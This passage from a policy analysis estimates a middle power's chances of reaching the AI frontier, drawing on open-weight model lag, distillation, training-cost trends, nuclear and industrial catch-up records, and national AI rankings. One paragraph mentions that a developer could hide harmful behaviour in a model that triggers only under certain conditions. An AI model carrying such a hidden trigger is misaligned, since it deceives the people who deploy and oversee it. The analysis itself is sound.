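A newcomer may also achieve less per dollar than a leader. If a coalition spends 100 units but achieves only what a leader would with 70, its chance falls from 20 to 11 per cent when *r* is 2. Much of the difference would come from know-how. Frontier developers keep their most useful methods secret, and the quickest way to learn them is to hire people who have used them, which Leicht calls a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. He budgets $10 billion just to replace the company shares that new staff would forfeit by leaving their old employers. He also expects this route to narrow as developers split their staff into teams that know less about one another's work.

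A new project would also need coding agents, which already do much of the programming at frontier developers. The best ones are American, so the project would have to rent them from its competitors until it had built its own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models, and that other companies may do the same.

Chips matter most. The coalition would need about 3 million from American suppliers, and Washington could block the sales. Abecassis and colleagues assume that access would continue. Leicht would have the coalition protect its access by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that chipmakers need if the United States withheld chips. These include the advanced lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby for the project. He calls this strategy a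 highly risky bet because it uses up the coalition's best bargaining power.

These risks multiply. If the coalition has a 20 per cent chance of success with a steady supply of chips, and an even chance of keeping that supply, its overall chance is 10 per cent. If its members also have only an even chance of staying together for four years, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent.

Members may well leave. The United States could offer one of them new data centres or an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. He suggests that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start and be unable to take it back. A member that left would then lose what it had contributed, but governments would also be more reluctant to join.

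The coalition changes what a smaller state gives up by agreeing not to build. If Australia spent 10 units a year alone, about 0.6 per cent of its GDP, it would have a 0.25 per cent chance of success when *r* is 2, and its option to build would be worth nothing. In a coalition with the EU and Canada that spent 100 units, it would pay slightly less than 10. If the members divided the 300-unit gain in proportion to GDP, Australia's part would be about 24 units. But Australia gives up that much only if the coalition is certain to form. If the chance is one in ten, it gives up about 2 units, and Leicht thinks the real chance is close to zero.

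## Can open models, distillation and cheaper training bring a latecomer close?

A state without half a trillion dollars has cheaper ways to get a strong model. It can adapt an open-weight model, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one ("distillation"), or wait until today's capabilities become cheap to train. All of these build on work the leaders have already done, so they raise the near-miss chance *q* much more than the success chance *p*.

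### Adapting open weights

To adapt an open-weight model, a state needs the published parameters, data in its own language or field, and a modest amount of compute for further training. Most governments that sponsor a model do this. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that American companies had made nearly two-thirds of the starting models that projects in the CNAS index had disclosed by January 2026. Only one project used Alibaba's Qwen before 2025, but one new project used it in every quarter of that year.

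When a state adapts an open model, the result is usually about as capable as the original, but better at the local language or task. The original also gets older while the state works on it. The United Arab Emirates published K2-Think in September 2025, building on Qwen 2.5 models that Alibaba had released a year earlier.

More ambitious work can add general capability. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a very large body of text. A state could in principle do the same with someone else's base model, but it would need staff and infrastructure like Z.ai's.

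How close this route can bring a state therefore depends mainly on how far the best open models trail. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed by four months on average, counting back each day to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Four months is a low estimate, because the lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching up with. The average difference in score was also 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

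Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. The lag is 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, probably because developers of open models train more towards the public tests. The private figure may be somewhat too high, since testers often use outside hosting companies, which sometimes run open models badly.

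Estimates for hacking skills fall in between. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been 6–10 months through most of 2025. Using a different set of tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

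All of these figures are well inside the range that defines a near-frontier system, so a state that can download and run the best open model already has one, without any national programme.

### Who publishes the best open models

Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. When *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with Chinese models alone, the results since mid-2024 were almost the same. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8.

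The short lag is therefore evidence about what Chinese companies can do. They work with less compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. But Chinese companies have excellent researchers and years of practice in training large models. A country that starts now with the same budget would probably do worse.

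Other states that fall back on open models also depend on a few foreign companies. Meta decided not to publish the weights of Muse Spark, partly because of safety tests, and Alibaba has released some recent Qwen models only as a paid service. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of national models, argues that the cost of frontier training will eventually lead other developers to stop publishing weights too. If releases stopped, states could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier each month.

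Some governments will not trust Chinese models for sensitive work. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model so that it appears only under certain conditions, and that researchers cannot yet reliably detect this. The risk matters little to a canton that translates documents on its own computers, but an army that wants AI to plan operations may find that the best open model adds almost nothing to its fallback.

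### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains its own model, the "student", to give similar answers. The developer avoids much of the costly trial and error that produced the teacher's abilities. Distillation needs little data by the standards of the field. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

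A distilled model's performance depends heavily on its size. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. DeepSeek distilled it into several Qwen models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and they may do better on well-known benchmarks than in ordinary use.

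Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the cut is fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute performs like one with four-tenths, which is much closer but still behind. The developer also has to do some of the hardest work itself, because reasoning skills come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error.

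Distillation also requires access to a stronger model, and American developers made that harder in 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. *Against Comparative Advantage* reports that Anthropic then clamped down on educational accounts and introduced stricter checks for research organisations and start-ups. A national AI programme would probably use accounts like these. Anthropic and OpenAI also limited some of their most capable models to selected customers, mainly for safety reasons, so latecomers without access cannot distil from them.

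The investment firm Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation harder, slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but doubts that it will stop state-backed efforts. A smaller state would take a bigger risk by distilling models in secret, because it could lose access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, part of its fallback, if either company caught it.

A state can avoid that risk by distilling an open-weight model, as was done with DeepSeek-R1. But open models already lag the frontier, and the distilled model is usually weaker than the original, so the main gain is a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

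### Waiting for training to get cheaper

A state can also train a model from scratch once the price has fallen far enough. How long this takes follows from two numbers. Suppose a leader spends *K* to train a model with some capability, and the cost of training an equally capable model then falls by a factor *e* each year. (Here *e* is a number to estimate, not the mathematical constant.) After *t* years the cost is *K*/*e<sup>t</sup>*. A state whose budget is a fraction *f* of the leader's can afford the model when

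*K*/*e<sup>t</sup>* = *fK*.

*K* cancels, which leaves *e<sup>t</sup>* = 1/*f*, and taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*e*).

| State's budget as a share of the leader's | *e* = 3 | *e* = 6 | *e* = 16 | *e* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Each tenfold cut in a state's budget adds the same number of years to its lag behind the frontier, so money matters less on this route than in a contest for first place. With a hundredth of the leader's budget, a state gets within two years of the frontier only if *e* is at least 10. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. A hundredth of that is $66 million, which many governments could afford. But that covers only the final run, and MiniMax and Z.ai both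 use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Published estimates of *e* differ widely. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

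The lowest and highest estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, which improved quickly in those years. It also fitted its trend only to the models that used the least compute for their capability. Its figure therefore describes the world's most efficient developers, whom a newcomer would have to match.

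Both estimates also depend on what counts as the same capability. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepts that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls roughly 16- to 26-fold a year, but thinks this overstates real catch-up. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. They are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training the model to running it.

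Open-weight models give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Their lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same were true of cost, the logarithm of *e* would be half as large, and an estimate of 16 from public benchmarks would fall to about 4. A state with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then wait 3.3 years instead of 1.7.

Two cases fit the formula to different degrees. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with roughly a ninth of the training compute. That implies an *e* of about 14, or about 8 counting from GPT-4's first release in March 2023. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. By a speculative estimate of o1's compute, R1 used about a tenth as much, which would need an *e* of about 600.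 OpenAI had just shown that training models to reason at length worked, and other developers copied the idea within months. The formula assumes that the compute needed falls steadily, so it misses jumps like this one.

The wait could be longer than the table suggests. Some improvements help only developers with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed 10- to 50-fold at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from better training data, and private data is harder to copy than a published method.

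The leaders' budgets are growing too. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If it grows 2.5-fold a year while the state's budget stays the same and *e* is 6, the state falls about half a year further behind each year.

Even with a favourable *e*, a state with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait more than a year to train a model no better than one it could have downloaded months earlier. Training its own model would therefore give it control over the model and more reason to trust it, but not better performance.

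### What open weights do to the forgone option

Open-weight models make it easier to build a near-frontier system, so they raise *q*. They also give the state a near-frontier system even if it does nothing, so they raise the fallback, *A*. The first effect raises the value of the forgone option, and the second lowers it.

In the earlier example, a state has a success chance of 0.05, a near-miss chance of 0.4 and an option worth 60 units. If open weights double its near-miss chance to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the option doubles in value. But if the state can also get most of the benefit of a near-frontier system from a free download, its fallback rises by, say, 120 units, and the option is worth only 18.

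| | *q* | *F* − *A* | *N* − *A* | Option value *O* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without open weights | 0.4 | 2,000 | 150 | 60 |
| Open weights raise only *q* | 0.8 | 2,000 | 150 | 120 |
| Open weights raise *q* and *A* | 0.8 | 1,880 | 30 | 18 |

As long as an attempt is worth making, each unit added to the fallback lowers the option's value by *p* + *q*, here 0.85. The rise in *q* adds 60 units to that value, so the option loses value overall if the fallback rises by more than about 71 units. That is a little under half of the 150-unit gap between the old fallback and a near-frontier system. A foreign open model probably closes more than half of that gap for a state that mostly wants AI for offices and hospitals, so its option probably loses value. It may close much less for a state that wants AI for intelligence work and distrusts Chinese models, so open weights could make that state's option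 more valuable.

Low prices also strengthen the fallback. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

An agreement could also take away part of the fallback. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose would bind Chinese developers too, so they could no longer publish stronger open models. Every other state would lose access to those future models, including states that could never have built one. This loss is separate from *O*, so a state could reasonably ask for compensation for it even if its chance of reaching the frontier were zero.

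### Will the gap widen?

Some observers expect open models, and latecomers with them, to fall further behind. Leicht told Reed that if the leading companies keep their best coding agents for their own researchers, a new project without even basic versions will see the gap grow from the start. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the leaders' gains from using their own models in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Restricted access would also widen the gap by making distillation harder.

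The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. However, the gap shrank in AISI's hacking tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, but not in government tests of its hacking skills.

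All of these measures compare today's open model with an older closed one and leave out abilities that no open model has yet matched, so they can miss a widening gap. They also leave out most models that companies have not released widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 trails by 4.4–5.3 months on Epoch's index. It also projects when Chinese developers will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected customers in April 2026. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gives late December 2026, a lag of almost nine months. The trend for Chinese developers as a whole gives March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

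These projections rest on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on straight trend lines, but they can be tested. The essay's 90 per cent range for the Chinese trend ends in June 2027. If no open model has matched Mythos Preview by then, the leaders are probably pulling away. If one matches it by the end of 2026, that would suggest that withholding the best models did little to slow the followers.

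The leaders could also pull away because they have more chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as saying that the gap may be widening. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models keep closing the gap within months. He thinks whether this continues depends on how well companies can protect their best models from cheaper imitation.

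A wider gap would not necessarily lower the price of a state's restraint. It would reduce the state's chance of success, *p*, but it would also weaken its fallback relative to the frontier, raising *F* − *A*. If *p* halved and *F* − *A* doubled, the first term of the formula would stay the same, and the state would give up just as much by agreeing not to try for the frontier.

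## How often have states caught up in strategic technologies?

Chips, budgets and training costs show what a state would need for a serious attempt. Past attempts give a base rate, the share of comparable programmes that succeeded. Scholars have the best count for nuclear weapons, because they have spent decades working out which governments tried to build them and when.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that some 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and that ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Accounts of his paper differ on how many launched a programme. Harvard's Belfer Center, one of its two publishers, gives 17, while the other publisher's summary and a news story by Gudbergsdottir for the institute where Bleek teaches give 16. The success rate among countries that launched a programme is therefore 59 or 63 per cent. Among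 all 31 countries, it is 32 per cent.

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, counts a country as "considering" nuclear weapons when its leaders look into whether a bomb is possible and desirable. It counts a country as "pursuing" them when it has an active programme to build one, or to be able to build one at short notice. The success chance *p* assumes a serious attempt, so the launched programmes are the better match. The 32 per cent is the success rate among all governments that took an interest, including those that looked into the bomb and went no further.

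### Seven out of seven, then three out of ten

Later nuclear weapons projects succeeded much less often than earlier ones, and those that did succeed took longer on average. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 states that decided to build a bomb. He measures the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first working weapon if there was no test. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded: South Africa in 5 years, Pakistan in 18 and North Korea in 29, an average of about 17. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria gave up or lost their programmes, and Iran's was unresolved when Hymans wrote.

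If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about 0.6 per cent of the time. So on this list the decline is probably real. The later rate is very uncertain, though, because ten cases are so few. If the true success rate is *p*, then about 95 per cent of the time the rate among ten projects will lie within 1.96 standard errors of it, and the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10). The true rates compatible with three successes in ten are therefore those for which

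|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10).

Estimates of how often states have caught up in strategic technologies run from about 11 to 60 per cent. A state with the lower chance would give up far less by abstaining than a state with the higher one, and the historical record is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The early record of seven out of seven also depends on whose list of weapons programmes is used. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) lists 21 countries with programmes up to 2002. Five of them started before 1970 and never got a bomb: Germany and Japan during the Second World War, then Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan. Hymans thinks Germany, Sweden and Taiwan made only tentative efforts, and he dates Yugoslavia's project from 1974. Jo and Gartzke also leave out Libya and Syria, which Hymans counts among the later failures,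 and include Argentina, which he says never had a weapons project.

On Jo and Gartzke's list, 7 of 12 early nuclear weapons programmes succeeded, compared with 3 of 9 later ones. The later successes include North Korea, which first tested a bomb after their data end. A difference this large in success rates would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Other lists show the same downward trend, as Hymans says, but it is weak on this one.

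| Comparison class | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that explored a programme (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Countries that launched one (Bleek) | 16 or 17 | 10 | 63% or 59% |
| Countries with a programme (Jo and Gartzke) | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Projects begun before 1970 (Hymans) | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Projects begun since 1970 (Hymans) | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Scholars also disagree about when a state succeeded. Hymans dates India's success to its 1974 test, ten years after its project began. Jo and Gartzke count India as a nuclear state only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. It will be even harder to say when a state has reached the AI frontier.

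### Why the later projects did worse

The decline surprised people who expected knowledge to spread. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling thought that within 10 to 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty building a nuclear bomb. In the 1990s American and Israeli officials mostly estimated that Iran would have one by 2000, and later estimates moved the date to 2005, 2010 and then 2015 (Hymans 2012, *Botching the Bomb*).

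Hymans blames political interference. A weapons project needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate, admit mistakes and solve unforeseen problems, so managers have to give scientists resources and control over their own work. Governments with professional civil services usually do this. Rulers who can overrule any official tend to bully the scientists instead, and the more they want the bomb, the more they interfere.

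Iraq is his main example. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked how long it would take to run the first gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. The head of the team thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel also made scientists duplicate one another's work and abruptly changed the method of enrichment. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought a full set of equipment from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in its packing crates.

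China under Mao seems to contradict the thesis. It was poor, isolated and often in chaos, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from politics. The project finished three years ahead of schedule and two years before the Cultural Revolution, which sent some of the country's top nuclear scientists to work on pig farms.

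There are several rival explanations:

- **Treaties and supply controls.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 led to inspections and export controls. Hymans replies that these were weak until the early 1990s, about two decades after projects began to slow down.
- **Money.** The states that failed were richer per head, on average, than the states that succeeded.
- **Weak commitment.** France succeeded in under six years although several prime ministers tried to ignore the decision to build a bomb.
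- **Weaker industry and science.** Most early projects took place in developed countries and most later ones in developing countries.

Hymans accepts the last observation but thinks the difference in institutions matters more than the difference in wealth. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects reviews of his book, some of them doubtful about this argument, with his reply. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, points out that Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress. Kampani attributes more of the failure to Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry, and asks why the same government managed to build missiles and chemical weapons. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that the Soviet Union ran the second most efficient project in history under Stalin, whose power was barely restrained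 by institutions. Hymans answers that institutions create tendencies, which a good manager can overcome.

Fuhrmann's review allows a rough test. He uses the same index of government capacity as Hymans and names ten of the 17 states as having the kind of personal rule Hymans describes. Four of those ten got the bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the other seven. Hymans would move India to the second group, which would make the difference larger, but he also calls the index very crude.

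These explanations have different implications for AI. If bad management caused the failures, the low rate since 1970 is weak evidence about France, Canada or South Korea, which have professional civil services. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, concludes that American allies such as Japan and South Korea would be among the likeliest to succeed if they tried to build a bomb. But if supply controls caused the failures, the low rate applies to any state that depends on foreign equipment, as all the middle powers do for AI chips. Both probably contributed. The Iraqi evidence for mismanagement is strong, but it comes from the case that fits the thesis best, and nobody has measured how much management matters relative to other causes.

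### Some of the failures were bargains

Jo and Gartzke's notes suggest that several states could have finished the nuclear projects they abandoned, so counting those projects as failures may be misleading. South Korea ordered work on a bomb in 1971 and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, after the United States guaranteed its protection. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure. Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes together in 1990, after years of improving relations.

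These governments gave up an option, and at least one of them received something in return. They also had better technical prospects than Libya. A base rate that counts them as failures underestimates *p*, because it mixes projects that could not succeed with projects that governments were persuaded to stop. Excluding South Korea, Brazil and the unresolved case of Iran from Hymans's later group would raise the rate from 30 per cent to 43 per cent, or three out of seven.

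South Korea's case is also the closest precedent for compensating a state for not building frontier AI. South Korea received a US promise of protection, which no other country could have made as credibly. The promise reduced its need for the bomb, which raised the fallback *A* in the option formula.

### Chips, computers and aircraft

Governments build nuclear weapons in secret, whereas frontier AI is mostly a commercial product, so chips, computers and airliners may be better comparisons. Nobody has counted attempts to catch up in these industries as carefully as attempts to build the bomb, so they provide examples but no success rate.

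| Programme | Began | Public support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's memory chips | 1983 | Cheap, state-directed credit for large companies | Samsung led the world market by 1992 |
| Taiwan's contract chipmaking | 1976 | State research institute, then nearly half the shares of TSMC | TSMC passed Intel around 2018 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | 1982 | About ¥54 billion over ten years, roughly $400 million | Ended in 1992 without a successful product |
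| Airbus | 1970 | State loans, worth $18 billion by the American government's count | Delivered more airliners than Boeing from 2003 |
| China's C919 airliner | 2008 | $49–72 billion, by an outside estimate | Entered service in 2023 with foreign engines |
| China's national chip funds | 2014 | About 690 billion yuan in three rounds, or some $95 billion | 7-nanometre chips about five years after TSMC |

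Samsung entered the market for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, with a design licensed from the American company Micron. It lost heavily in the mid-1980s but kept building factories through the slump. A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan then raised the price of Japanese chips, which helped Samsung. Taiwan's state research institute licensed its first modern chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976. In 1987 the government helped found TSMC, which made chips that other companies had designed, so its customers were companies that a newcomer selling its own designs would have had to compete with.

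Japan's Fifth Generation project started closer to the frontier than either. Its researchers wanted to build computers that reasoned by formal logic, running many steps in parallel on special hardware. They built working machines, but ordinary workstations improved so quickly that by the end of the project they could do much of the same work more cheaply, and few customers wanted software written for the special machines. The project's budget was about what a typical country outside the ten biggest spenders has disclosed for AI.

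Airbus, a partnership of European manufacturers that started with France and Germany, began with a twin-engine wide-body airliner, which American manufacturers did not sell. It bought the engines from General Electric. China's C919 also uses foreign engines, made by American and French companies, but it competes directly with established Airbus and Boeing models and sells almost entirely to Chinese airlines. China's chip programme has spent more than any other programme in the table, but the country's leading chip manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. When Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese 7-nanometre chip in 2023, TSMC was already producing at 3 nanometres.

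Catching up has also been hard in military aircraft. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could match a new class of British battleship within a few years. China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite large-scale espionage, because blueprints leave out much of what engineers know from having built earlier aircraft. Similarly, the most useful methods for training large models are unpublished. But software is easier to copy than a jet engine, and DeepSeek-R1 came out only 4.3 months after o1-preview, which is faster than any catch-up in military aviation.

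### What the successes had in common

The three clear successes, South Korea, Taiwan and Airbus, all combined public money with technology bought or licensed from the leaders and sales in the leaders' home market. The Fifth Generation project sold almost nothing, and China's programmes lost access to important suppliers. Access was not enough for Libya, which lacked people who could use what it bought. Hymans similarly argues that foreign help does much for well-managed projects and little for badly managed ones.

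Selling abroad also helped governments tell good projects from bad. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Korea's government tied cheap credit to export performance, a policy economists call "export discipline". Companies could not hide poor products by selling them to their own government, because they also had to win foreign buyers, who had no reason to accept poor quality. A national AI model whose main customers are ministries lacks this check. Public benchmarks and leaderboards could partly replace it if the government is willing to use them. Reviewing Hymans's book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) similarly concluded that a nuclear programme is more likely to fail when nobody directs it towards specific, realistic outcomes.

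The successes also took a long time. Samsung needed about nine years, Airbus 33 and Taiwan about 42, from its licence from RCA to TSMC passing Intel. Few governments last that long, and AI plans rarely look more than five years ahead. The time needed to catch up affects how much a state gives up by signing an agreement. If a country 20 years from catching up signs a five-year agreement that stops everyone, it loses five years of progress, but the leaders don't advance either. If the agreement stops only the followers, the same five years could put the frontier out of reach.

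### A target that moves

The most important difference between the bomb and AI is that the bomb is a fixed target. North Korea's test in 2009 only had to achieve what the United States had achieved in 1945. Satellite navigation is similar, since a working national system is useful even if the American one is better. A state trying to reach the AI frontier has to catch leaders who keep improving.

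Suppose a state starts two years behind the leaders and makes *s* times as much progress as they do each year. It reaches today's frontier after 2/*s* years. Reaching the moving frontier takes longer, because the gap shrinks by only *s* − 1 years each year. If *s* is greater than 1, the state closes the gap in 2/(*s* − 1) years.

| State's speed relative to the leaders, *s* | Years to today's frontier | Years to the moving frontier |
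|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | never |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |

A state that starts two years behind the leaders and moves as fast as they do would reach today's frontier in two years, but would still be two years behind. In a record of bomb projects this would count as a success, but in AI it is at best a near miss. To catch up within the four years that Leicht's plan covers, the state would have to move 50% faster than companies that outspend it. The nuclear rates are therefore a better guide to *p* + *q*, the chance of reaching the frontier or ending just behind it, than to *p* alone.

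The speed in this calculation can change. A newcomer can copy, so it moves fastest when it is far behind and slows down as it runs out of things to copy, which makes the last few months of the gap the hardest to close. But a change in technology can wipe out part of the leaders' advantage, as Airbus found with the two-engine wide-body. If progress in AI came to depend less on compute and more on some new method, a smaller state might have a similar chance to catch up, but it would have to notice the change early and still have a competent team at the time.

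The history of aircraft suggests that catching up can be hard even when a technology changes slowly. Airbus put the A320 into service in 1988 and its re-engined successor in 2016, so the design that China set out to match changed little over decades. China's C919 still took 15 years. Memory chips changed faster, with a new generation about every three years, and Samsung caught up. The pace of change therefore does not by itself determine whether a state catches up. But none of these industries moved as fast as AI, where leading models become ordinary within a year.

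AI also differs in ways that favour the newcomer. Nuclear projects faced air strikes, sabotage and inspections, and most buyers of restricted equipment had to use smugglers. A Canadian company can order Nvidia chips openly, at least while the US government allows it. And several developers can be at the frontier at once, just as several countries are nuclear powers.

### Attempts that left no record

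All of these rates count only attempts that scholars know about. Syria's project came to light because of Israel's air strike in 2007, and South Africa revealed its bombs only in 1993, after it had dismantled them. Small projects that failed quietly are the easiest to miss, so the true success rate is probably lower than the published one. Outside nuclear weapons, the bias towards successes is likely to be worse, because people remember Airbus and forget programmes like France's Plan Calcul. France launched the plan in 1966 to create a national computer industry, and ten years later its main company merged with the partly American Honeywell Bull.

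Large AI programmes are harder to hide, since they need data centres and imported chips, but it is difficult to decide which ones to count. Most of the 184 projects in the CNAS index never aimed at the frontier, so their failure to reach it is no evidence about *p*. If a serious attempt requires spending about as much as a leading developer, no government outside the United States and China has yet made one.

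A bigger gap in the evidence is that some countries never tried. On the higher count of launched programmes, 14 of Bleek's 31 countries explored building a bomb but never launched a programme. The success rate would be 32 per cent if all 14 had gone ahead and failed, and 77 per cent if they had all succeeded. Some, like Sweden, had strong industries and might well have succeeded. Others probably stopped because they expected to fail.

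For AI, the second group, states that never start a serious programme, is likely to be larger, because governments can see the price of a frontier data centre in advance and most cannot pay it. The states that do start will be the ones with the best chances, so even an accurate estimate of their success rate would be too high for the average state that signs an agreement.

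## Do national AI rankings show who could reach the frontier?

The record of past programmes gives at best an average success rate for all the states that tried, but pricing one state's restraint requires an estimate for that state. A national AI ranking looks like a quick way to get one. Five of the best-known rankings come from Stanford University, the newspaper *The Observer*, the consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

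| Ranking | Latest edition | Coverage | Weights | Leaders outside the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Global AI Vibrancy Tool | November 2025, data for 2024 | 36 countries | Set by experts, adjustable by users | India, South Korea, UK |
| *The Observer* (formerly Tortoise Media), Global AI Index | 2025 | 93 countries, 108 indicators | Fixed and unequal | Singapore, UK, South Korea |
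| Oxford Insights, Government AI Readiness Index | January 2026 | 195 countries, 69 indicators | Apparently unequal | France, UK, Netherlands |
| IMF, AI Preparedness Index | Data for 2023 | 174 countries, 28 indicators | Equal across four groups | Singapore |
| BCG, comparison of AI supply | 2026 | The two leaders and selected middle powers, 19 indicators | Equal within each of six inputs | EU |

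The publishers ask different questions. The World Bank separates adopting AI that others built, adapting it to local needs and advancing the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *What does the World Bank report say about India's AI readiness*. The IMF's index is about adoption, and its indicators include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post (Puerta Pereira, 2025, *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*). In the Oxford Insights report, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ask how far a government can harness AI for the public's benefit.

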